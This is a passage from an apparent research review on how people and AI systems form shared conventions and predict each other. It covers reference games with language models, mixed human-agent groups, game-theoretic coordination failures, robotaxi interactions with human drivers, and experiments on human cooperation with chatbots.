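A month earlier, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported that even two copies of a model got worse with practice. (An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.) In each pair, a director described 12 baskets in a fixed order, and a matcher had to pick them out of a larger set and put them in that order. Partners could send as many messages as they liked. They kept the same roles for all four rounds, so the results show what happened when the AI system did the describing.

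Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% in human pairs but fell from 92% to 77% in pairs of GPT-5.2 copies. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets and a person matched them, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some people asked clarifying questions at first and then gave up. When a person described the baskets and GPT-5.2 matched them, accuracy started lower than in any other arrangement and did not improve. These pairs also needed the most words and messages.

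Both experiments found that mixed pairs did worse than human pairs, but they contradicted each other on pairs of copies of the same model. Members of both teams investigated the contradiction together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of the newer GPT-5.5. Half the games used a prompt like the one in the basket study, which asked the model to be informative but concise. The other half used a prompt like the one in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which included the line "SERIOUSLY—in later rounds just 1-2 words".

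With the general advice, GPT-5.2 pairs wrote about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and neither shortened much over time. The blunt instruction cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used about 33 words to describe all 12 baskets, reusing its earlier words completely, with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost some accuracy when it wrote less. A model can therefore produce short, stable labels when a prompt requires them, but neither model did so with only general advice and a growing history.

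The prompt explains the difference in length, but it probably doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the original basket study, because accuracy was high with both prompts in the follow-up. A more likely cause is that the original study showed the model each round's images only once, as a person would see them. A transcript of the first round might still contain "the tall hamper", but the model could no longer see the basket those words referred to. Jones and colleagues kept the earlier images available, and so did the follow-up.

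Reasoning effort may have contributed too. In the basket study, GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off so that it would answer quickly. With reasoning on, pairs of copies scored 92% to 100% in the last round, though Zeng and colleagues ran each setting only once or twice.

Equally small tests also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs ended between 8% and 63%, well below pairs of copies of the same model. If that result holds up, much of the difficulty comes from differences between the partners, whether or not one of them is a person.

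Training can reduce the problem, at least when the AI system does all the describing. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma-3-12B, on simulated games. The model wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a second model tried to identify the picture from each. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the shortest successful description to any that was longer or had failed.

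The trained model then described pictures from sets of four to people over 20 rounds. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to its descriptions than to those of models without this training. The training had to reward both success and brevity. When it rewarded only success, messages became slightly longer over a game, and when it rewarded only brevity, an AI listener's accuracy was close to chance.

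These people had an easier job than the students working with GPT-5. They chose from four pictures instead of ten, and they only listened, so the model never had to understand a label a person had invented. Photographs were also easier because they have ordinary names. For the tangrams, Vaduguru and colleagues first had to adapt the part of the model that processes images, using descriptions written by people, so the model had learned something about how people see these figures before the convention training began. This fits Jones and colleagues' explanation, although no experiment has yet isolated the effect of that step.

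### Who adapts to whom?

A pair can settle on the person's label, the AI system's, or a mixture of the two. In the experiments with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, people often proposed short labels and the model went back to its own phrases. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with the older GPT-4.1. A Helper who could see a target pattern told a Worker which four of 24 easily confused pieces to use and where to put them. People were more likely to adopt GPT-4.1's labels than it was to adopt theirs, but pairs solved no more puzzles by the fourth trial than at the start.

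Repeating a partner's words doesn't prove that the two parties mean the same thing. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people described pieces for GPT-4.1 to choose. When the person couldn't see its board, GPT-4.1 often gave vague descriptions of the pieces it had chosen and sometimes just repeated the person's ambiguous description. It rarely asked which piece the person meant, and people rarely corrected it. A measure of shared wording would count a repeated description as agreement even if GPT-4.1 had picked the wrong piece.

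In another experiment, people influenced the model more than it influenced them. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, taught people and Llama 3 70B invented words such as "watopo" for objects that varied in shape, colour and number. Fifteen people then played a reference game with the model, believing it was a person. The pairs developed vocabularies that worked reliably, and their words came to resemble those of human pairs more than those of model pairs.

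Several features of the design helped. The software kept an updated vocabulary list in the model's prompt and marked whether the last exchange about each object had succeeded. The model also received each object as text, for example as shape 2, orange, one item, rather than as a picture. Because the relevant features were already spelled out, the two parties could disagree only about what to call the object, not about how to see it. This removed the difficulty that Jones and colleagues think defeats mixed pairs.

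### When AI agents join a group

Researchers were adding AI agents to human groups well before language models could hold a conversation. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported that simple bots with slightly random behaviour helped networks of people coordinate. Randomness can help when a group is stuck in an arrangement that no member can improve alone, because an odd move gives the others a reason to change. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment in which bots influenced who was connected to whom in a game where people could contribute to a common good. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, though that game is more about incentives than conventions.

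Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested what happens when the agents are language models with their own wording. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds, and all groups described the same tangram in every round. The platform paired members at random each round, and each partner wrote a one-sentence description without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning, and this score determined their pay. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The people were students in China writing in English, who knew only that some partners might be AI agents.

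Agreement here means the average similarity between all members' final descriptions, agents included. Identical descriptions would score 1.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

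The groups with the fewest and the most agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on very different descriptions. With three agents, the shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" dominated, and analogies to real things had almost disappeared. The six people in this group were less satisfied with the final description than the people in the group with three agents.

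When agents made up 12.5% of participants, they appeared to move towards the people's initial wording more than the people moved towards theirs, but three agents are too few to establish this. When agents made up 33.3% or more, people moved further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them. As in Bin Tareaf's LLM-only populations, copies of one model shared similar leanings from the start, so someone who met several of them heard much the same description each time, whereas other people's descriptions varied.

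To explain how this influence lasted, Chen and colleagues measured adoption, which is how far a participant's wording moves towards a partner's, and persistence, which is how closely it matches the participant's own wording from the round before. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more than agents did. Everyone became more persistent later, but the increase was much larger for people, whose wording had shifted before it settled. The agents' wording stayed closer to what they had used at the start.

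The researchers then changed these tendencies through the prompt, while keeping the share of agents at 33.3%. They also measured the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions (such as seeing an animal or a set of triangles) to their influence on the individual words. A ratio below 1 means that the agents influenced the words more than the ideas.

- Agents told to imitate their partners did not significantly change agreement. The ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.34, so they had less say over the ideas.
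- Agents told to keep their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6%, while the ratio rose to 1.30. They made agreement harder but had more influence on what the group agreed about.

These stubborn agents could make small adjustments, unlike the committed minorities in naming games. They did not get the group to agree on a single description within 40 rounds.

Replacing the agents with a weaker model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725 and lowered the ratio to 0.46. Chen and colleagues argue that the weaker model couldn't keep its wording consistent, so it influenced people less and they could converge among themselves. This explanation is incomplete, because with eight agents in a group of 24, more than half of the pairs in the agreement score include an agent. The score could hardly have been so high unless the weaker agents' final descriptions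 were also fairly close to everyone else's.

Chance differences between groups could also explain the results. The number of participants implies that each condition had only one group of 24. Members of a group influence one another, so 24 people and agents who settle on "rabbit" are closer to one observation than to 24. The reported significance tests therefore probably make the results look more certain than they are. The drop at 33.3% has the best support, because three separate groups with the stronger model (the standard one and the two with altered prompts) all ended well below the all-human group. The evidence for the rise at 12.5% and the recovery at 75% comes from one group each.

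The task also limits what we can conclude from the percentages. Nobody had to pick out the figure from a description, so a group could agree on a sentence that would be useless to a newcomer. Although people lost pay when their wording didn't match, they had no other stake in whether the figure was called a rabbit or some triangles. A team at work, by contrast, may have good reasons to prefer its own terms.

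Newer models could produce different results. The mixed groups used Qwen2.5 models, and the mixed pairs in the tangram and basket games used GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, all of which have since been superseded. The follow-up with GPT-5.5 paired the model only with copies of itself, so its 97.5% accuracy doesn't measure how well it would do with a person.

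## How does a wrong prediction of a partner make coordination fail?

A director who wrongly expects the matcher to understand "leaping dancer" loses the round for both of them. A wrong prediction about an opponent can be harmless or even help.

### The same mistake in two games

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-move game. The AI system goes left or right, then the person sees this move and goes left or right. The two moves lead to one of four numbers.

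| | Person then goes left | Person then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **AI goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **AI goes right** | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive version, the number is the AI's score, and the person tries to keep it low. The AI goes right because a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 there and to 1 on the left. If the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7, so planning for a perfect opponent guarantees it at least 3.

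In the cooperative version, both players receive the number. An AI that predicts perfect play goes left and expects 8. If the person then goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the table.

Suppose the person makes a mistake with probability e. Going left has an average payoff of 8(1 − e) + e, or 8 − 7e. Going right has an average payoff of 7(1 − e) + 3e, or 7 − 4e. The AI should therefore go right once e is above one third. An AI that assumes perfect play goes left and expects 8, but with a partner who errs half the time it averages 4.5, while going right would average 5. An AI that overestimates the error rate can also lose points, because going right with a partner who never errs gives 7 instead of 8 every time.

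The threshold of one third assumes that the person makes mistakes equally often on both sides. If the left side is confusing and the right side is so simple that nobody gets it wrong, the AI should go right once the chance of a mistake on the left is above one seventh. So the AI needs to know where its partner makes mistakes as well as how often.

### Two cars at a narrow gap

Only the AI has to predict anything in that game, because the person sees the AI's move before choosing. When both sides choose at once, both can predict wrongly. Suppose two cars reach a gap wide enough for one.

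| | Other goes | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **One goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **One yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. If a driver thinks the other will yield with probability q, the average payoff is 2q − 10(1 − q), or 12q − 10, for going and q for yielding. Going is better only when q is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

Suppose both drivers put q at 0.95. Going is worth 1.4 to each and yielding 0.95, so both go and they collide. If both put q at 0.8, going is worth −0.4 and yielding 0.8, so both stop. Each driver chose the best response to their own prediction, and neither estimate is outlandish. But the drivers who collided each thought there was a 5% chance of the other going, when the other was certain to go. The drivers who stopped overestimated that chance, since the other was certain to stop. Either of them could have gone safely and scored 2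 instead of 1, as long as the other still stopped.

### Why experience may not correct the error

Drivers who meet repeatedly can still mispredict each other, even if they learn from every meeting. Suppose the two cautious drivers meet at the gap every morning and each keeps a count, starting as if the other had yielded in 8 of 10 earlier meetings. Each time both stop, each driver adds one yield and one meeting to the count. After 13 stops the count is 21 of 23, or 0.913, which is just above the threshold, so on the fourteenth morning both drivers go, each expecting the other to yield.

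Each driver's record of the other is accurate, but each wrongly treats it as evidence of a fixed habit, when the other driver is learning from the same 13 stops. After the crash, the count falls to 21 of 24, so both go back to yielding. They crash again after only ten more stops, because each still adjusts to the other's behaviour without allowing for the other doing the same.

A small difference between the drivers is enough to prevent the first crash. If one of them starts with a count of 10 out of 12, that driver goes on the twelfth morning, while the other, whose estimate is still 0.905, yields. After that, every meeting strengthens the expectation of the one who went that the other will yield, and the expectation of the one who yielded that the other will go, so a convention forms. Similarity helped copies of a language model agree on a name, but here the two actions have to differ,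 so putting the same software in both cars would not help unless something else, such as who arrived first, broke the tie.

Partners may also reason to different depths. Level-k models describe these depths as numbered levels, and *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to lane changes. A level-0 driver follows a fixed policy without considering how others will respond. A level-1 driver plays the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on.

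Suppose a level-0 driver always yields at the narrow gap, and every higher-level driver assumes the other reasons exactly one step less. A level-1 driver therefore goes, a level-2 driver yields, and a level-3 driver goes. Two drivers coordinate only if one has an odd level and the other an even one. A level-1 and a level-2 driver get through, but if the level-2 driver reasons one step further, both go and they crash. Deeper reasoning doesn't bring the drivers closer to agreement, because they can't both be right that the other reasons one step less.

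Level-k drivers agree on the payoffs, but players in a hypergame may not, because each acts on its own view of the game. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three levels, which differ from the levels of reasoning above. At level 0, no player misperceives the game. At level 1, each player has a private view of it. At level 2, the players also have views about each other's views.

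For example, a person may have learned that a robotaxi always gives way at the gap. The company then updates the software so that the car goes when it arrives first. The next time the car arrives first, both go, because the person still thinks going is safe and the car's planner assumes that the person knows the new rule. Neither has miscalculated, but the update changed only the car's model of the game.

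The hypergame paper criticises most earlier game-theoretic driving models for assuming that people know what every automated vehicle is trying to achieve. In its method, the automated vehicles estimate a human driver's priorities from the driver's movements. If the estimates are right, no vehicle would gain, under its model of the game, by changing its plan. The evidence comes from simulations in which the vehicles are given the driver's destination, information they would rarely have on a real road.

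### Errors about goals, ability, conventions and beliefs

A wrong prediction can have different causes that look the same to an observer. Suppose a cook in Overcooked stands still beside a pot that is one onion short, although her AI partner predicted that she would fetch the onion. She may want to make a different soup, be slow with the controls, be used to partners who always fetch the last onion, or not have noticed that the pot isn't full. The AI should help with the other soup in the first case, wait in the second, fetch the onion itself in the third, and draw her attention to the pot in the fourth.

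Researchers and regulators have documented failures of all these kinds:

- Goals: *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained only with partners who made onion soup, because onion soup earned the most reward. When a person set out to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled the plan.
- Ability: A planning program that Carroll and colleagues tested in the same game assumed that its partner would move optimally, but people are much slower.
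- Conventions: Drivers in California are supposed to stay behind police cars that are holding back traffic while officers clear a hazard. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars in November 2026, until officers swerved to block it.
- Beliefs: In the puzzle experiment where people couldn't see GPT-4.1's board, the model's vague descriptions would have been adequate only for someone who could see it.

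The robotaxi may have misread a convention, or its software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars' manoeuvre at all. The video doesn't show what the software predicted. But the incident fits a pattern. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued a recall later that month over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs the traffic. In both situations, other people's signals override the usual rules.

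### Human drivers and automated vehicles

Road traffic is the largest field test of coordination between people and AI systems. They interact mostly without words, and each side predicts what the other will do from small changes in speed and position.

Two vehicles can collide even when both try to give way, if one wrongly predicts what the other will do. This happened in Las Vegas in April 2025, when a car was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance publication, the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, but the car had stopped to let it pass, and they collided.

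In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the software could make at speeds above 40 miles per hour. The confidence mattered as much as the error, because a forecast that left a real chance of the car stopping would have favoured a plan that was safe whether or not it stopped. Going right is similarly the safer choice with an unreliable partner in Carroll and colleagues' game. Zoox changed the software in all 270 affected vehicles.

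It's hard to say how common such errors are. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 31% of disengagements, in which an automated system stops driving, involve either a failure to anticipate other road users or an unwanted manoeuvre. The estimate counts the two together, though only the first is a mis-prediction.

Robotaxis have a reputation for excessive caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either hurt someone or set off an airbag. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too careful. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only six of those happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, which is when a following driver is most likely to expect it to keep moving. Another 24 happened at stop signs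 and traffic lights, where inattention is a simpler explanation than a wrong prediction.

Caution has not made these cars more dangerous overall. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that a four-city study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymos than for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that such comparisons need careful adjustment, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to log even minor scrapes. If the adjusted figure is roughly right, the main harms of too much caution are lost time and blocked traffic.

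*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people respond to cars with different policies. Fifty drivers in a virtual-reality simulator approached crossings with yield signs, and an automated car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded and another never did. A third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers, so it responded to what the person did. The trial counts show how often the person crossed first.

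| Car's policy | All trials | Car had right of way | Person had right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Responds to the person | 116 of 200 (58%) | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |

The totals include a crossing where it was unclear who had right of way. Having right of way changed how often people went first by 24 percentage points with the responsive car, but by only 9 with the car that always yielded. Some of this difference would arise whatever drivers predicted, because when one car waits, the other usually crosses first. But people let the always-yielding car go first in 48 trials, even though it would have waited for them. In most of those trials, both sides probably hesitated, like the drivers who put q at 0.8.

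On real roads, people may take advantage of a car that gives way. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people who stand in front of the cars to taunt them, relying on the software not to move the car when someone is too close.

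In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for the same effect in recordings from Waymo's sensors. They compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 of a human driver cutting in front of another human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymos and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars. The difference remained when they compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the most extreme cut-ins, with gaps of less than 5 metres, made up a smaller share of those in front of Waymos (9.1%) than of those in front of human-driven cars (14.4%).

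Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that won't contest the gap, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and so judge the risk to be lower. In the second case, the drivers are predicting the Waymo correctly, but the Waymo is mispredicting them if its software has learned from traffic between people and so predicts wider gaps than it gets.

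The shorter gaps in front of the Waymo are well documented, but their cause is unclear. Cars that cut in front of the Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cars that cut in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the higher speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them. But a car that is ahead and pulling away needs less room, and the researchers did not match the two groups on this speed difference, so it could explain the shorter gaps.

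Drivers differ in how they react to automated cars. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports a driving experiment in which 13 participants described their reaction to the other vehicles' behaviour. Five said they had taken the initiative, and seven said they had become more conservative. If this small sample is typical, a car that predicts the average reaction will be wrong about many of the drivers it meets.

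### When a better prediction does not help

Better prediction usually helps, but an accurate prediction can be useless if it ignores its own effect on the partner. For example, a car might always yield at the narrow gap while its software predicts, correctly every time, that the other driver will go. The car then scores 0 at every meeting. If it had moved forward, the other driver might well have yielded, and the car would have scored 2. The software never gets data showing this, because the car's habit of yielding keeps making the prediction come true.

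The simulator results show how far off such a prediction could be. Software that learned only from meetings with the always-yielding car would estimate about a three in four chance that a person crosses first. But the same group of people crossed first only one time in twenty when the car never yielded. The car needs to predict how the person would respond to each action it might take. Broaddus and colleagues estimate something like this, which they call a response map. It predicts a driver's acceleration or braking from the positions of both cars over three seconds, after allowing half a second for the driver to react.

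Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the problem. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, distinguish open-loop models, which produce a whole path in advance, from closed-loop models, which react to new observations at each step, and note that many simulators replay recorded traffic. A recorded driver can't respond when the car under test does something new, so a high score on recordings doesn't show that the predictions will hold once the car acts on them.

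Because people leave about 2 metres less in front of a Waymo, Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least that much extra distance. But they acknowledge that the large gap a Waymo already keeps may give people room to cut in. Keeping more distance could therefore lead to more cut-ins through the same feedback.

Even a prediction that includes the partner's response can leave the predictor worse off. Suppose a car at the narrow gap perfectly predicts what any driver will do and always plays the best response. It will yield to every driver who is certain to go. A driver who knows this can go every time and score 2 without predicting anything else, while the car scores 0. The people who block robotaxis exploit the same tendency to yield.

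A less predictable car would be harder to exploit, so Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow automated cars some variability. In the gap game, if the car went at random in more than 1 of 11 meetings, the other driver's best response would be to yield. But the car would crash into anyone who hadn't learned this, so the idea is hard to recommend for real streets. Waymo has instead made its cars more assertive in general. According to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars now hesitate less and overtake more quickly because, the company says, passive driving disrupts traffic. Drivers who still rely on the old behaviour will then predict the cars wrongly, at least until they notice the change.

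Another approach is to plan for both sides together. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) have a car search for a pair of paths, one for itself and one for the human driver. For each pair, the software adds up how much each driver could gain by switching paths while the other kept theirs. A total of 0 means the pair is an equilibrium. The calculation took less than 50 milliseconds, and the team tried the system with a real car and a human driver at a crossing on a closed test track.

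In the narrow-gap example, this measure is 20 if both cars go, because each would gain 10 by yielding. It is 2 if both yield, because each would gain 1 by going. It is 0 if one car goes and the other yields, whichever car goes. The software can choose either of these two equilibria, but the person may be acting on the other one.

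## How well do people and AI systems predict each other, and does talking help?

At the narrow gap, the car and the human driver each need to predict what the other will do. Researchers have studied such predictions mostly in short games played for money.

### What people expect from a language model

The beauty contest is a guessing game that shows how much reasoning players expect from each other. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a version with three players. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100. The target is two thirds of the group's average, and whoever is closest to it wins £3, or shares it in a tie. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67. If nobody picks above 67, the target can't exceed about 44. Repeating this argument leads to 0, which is the equilibrium.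 Most people stop well before that, so a player who picks 0 often loses to someone who picked a number like 15.

Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' average choice fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. The second reason is odd, because the prize is £3 however the players split it, so cooperating gains the group nothing.

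Both predictions were wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each chose 50. This didn't hurt the students, since any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. If a student picks 0, for example, the target is 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

Some of the shift may reflect practice, because every student faced the models after playing against people. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was also the first task. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the fall in the average was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that result was borderline. They also report that the strongest strategic reasoners drove the change, though their counts for this group are inconsistent.

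### Expecting cooperation without returning it

People who expect an AI system to cooperate do not necessarily cooperate with it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to play one round of a game with a person or an AI agent, and to predict their partner's choice. The AI agents imitated choices that people had made in the same games, so it was reasonable to expect them to behave like people.

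In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The researchers also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 each, while a player who defects on a cooperative partner gets 50.

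| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. Participants cooperated significantly less with the AI only when they could earn more by defecting on a cooperative partner. The largest gap in cooperation was among second players in the Trust game, who already knew their partner had trusted them, so they had nothing to predict.

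Karpus and colleagues designed another game in which the partner takes a risk for the participant but has nothing extra to gain from it. When the partner was a person, 43% of participants returned the favour, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Participants who took advantage of the AI also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

Researchers call this lower cooperation with machines the machine penalty. In these experiments, people expected much the same behavior from human and machine partners, so mis-prediction does not explain the penalty. It is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call conflict, because people were more willing to gain at their partner's expense when the partner was a machine.

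How much less people cooperate with AI than with humans varies. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as humans or bots. People cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with bots, a difference that was not significant. Their reasons for defecting did differ. In 41% of defections against bots, people had expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 30% of defections against humans. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but people in Japan did not.

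A wish to exploit the partner may not explain every case. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that, in all five games studied, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. One was a coordination game, where a player usually has little to gain by letting the partner down.

### Stating what a partner believes and acting on it

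An AI system can misjudge people by expecting too little of them or too much. In the beauty contest, both models justified choosing 50 as a sensible middle choice, which suggests they expected little reasoning from the other players, though their prompt did not say whether those players were people. GPT-oss-120B made the opposite mistake in Aharon and colleagues' matching game by choosing the year of a football title over the obvious 2000. These are single examples from superseded models, so they don't establish whether language models generally overestimate how rational people are.

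A model can also describe a partner correctly but fail to use that description to predict what the partner will do. If a colleague hasn't heard that a meeting has moved from room 1 to room 2, a model may correctly answer that she thinks it is in room 1, but then predict that she will go to room 2. Many tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, include questions about what someone thinks but not about what they will do.

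*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a test called SimpleToM. GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of the questions about people's mental states, but its accuracy dropped to about 50% when it had to predict what those people would do and to about 15% when it had to judge whether their behaviour was reasonable.

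Newer models still show a gap between knowing what a partner believes and acting on that knowledge, at least in difficult tasks. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites EnactToM, a 2026 benchmark in which agents have to coordinate inside simulated environments. Leading models could report their partners' beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest tasks, which required them to use that information. Because these tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

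Ishfaq and Melo also examined 242 recorded failures in which LLM agents working as a team had not kept track of each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. They could clearly trace only 39 to one agent overlooking something specific about another. In one of these, a programmer agent wrote a time in a format the scheduling software couldn't read, and the agent testing its work checked the schedule before checking the format. The other failures had several possible causes, no clear gap in one agent's view of another, or too little evidence to tell. So even when a failure is recorded as one agent misunderstanding another, better prediction might not have fixed the problem. The researchers then tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed the model, so the attempt doesn't show whether models can learn to do better.

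All of these tests involved agents working with other agents. Yin and colleagues argue that such tests, and theory-of-mind tests of a model on its own, can't show how well it will work with a person. They cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people shared a workspace with an LLM agent in real time. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability did not significantly improve the team's performance, but helping people understand the agent did. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and people reported a heavier mental workload. Reading and writing messages takes attention away from the task, which matters more in real time than in a game that pauses until both players finish talking.

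### One conversation before play

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talking helps when a person and an AI have partly opposed interests. They recruited 234 people at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match was expected to last five rounds. Everyone played seven matches, each with a new partner.

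Three groups knew they were playing against an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2, which kept no memory of earlier matches. One couldn't talk to it, one chatted with it before the first round of each match, and one chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played against other participants and chatted before every round.

As with repeated house swaps, the best choice now depends on predicting the partner. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger, a policy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. Defecting on this partner gains 7 points once but loses 13 in every later round. With four more rounds expected, the later losses average 52 points, so two players who follow grim trigger are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

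A person choosing between these two policies has to predict which one the partner is following. If the partner is following grim trigger with probability p, the person averages 150p + 68(1 − p) points over the match by following grim trigger and 105p + 85(1 − p) by always defecting. Grim trigger is better when p is above about 27%. A conversation can raise p even though neither player can enforce the other's promises.

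| Partner and chat | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. That difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. The comparison is slightly uneven because human pairs had 40 seconds to chat, while people paired with GPT-5.2 had 120 seconds to allow for the software's delays.

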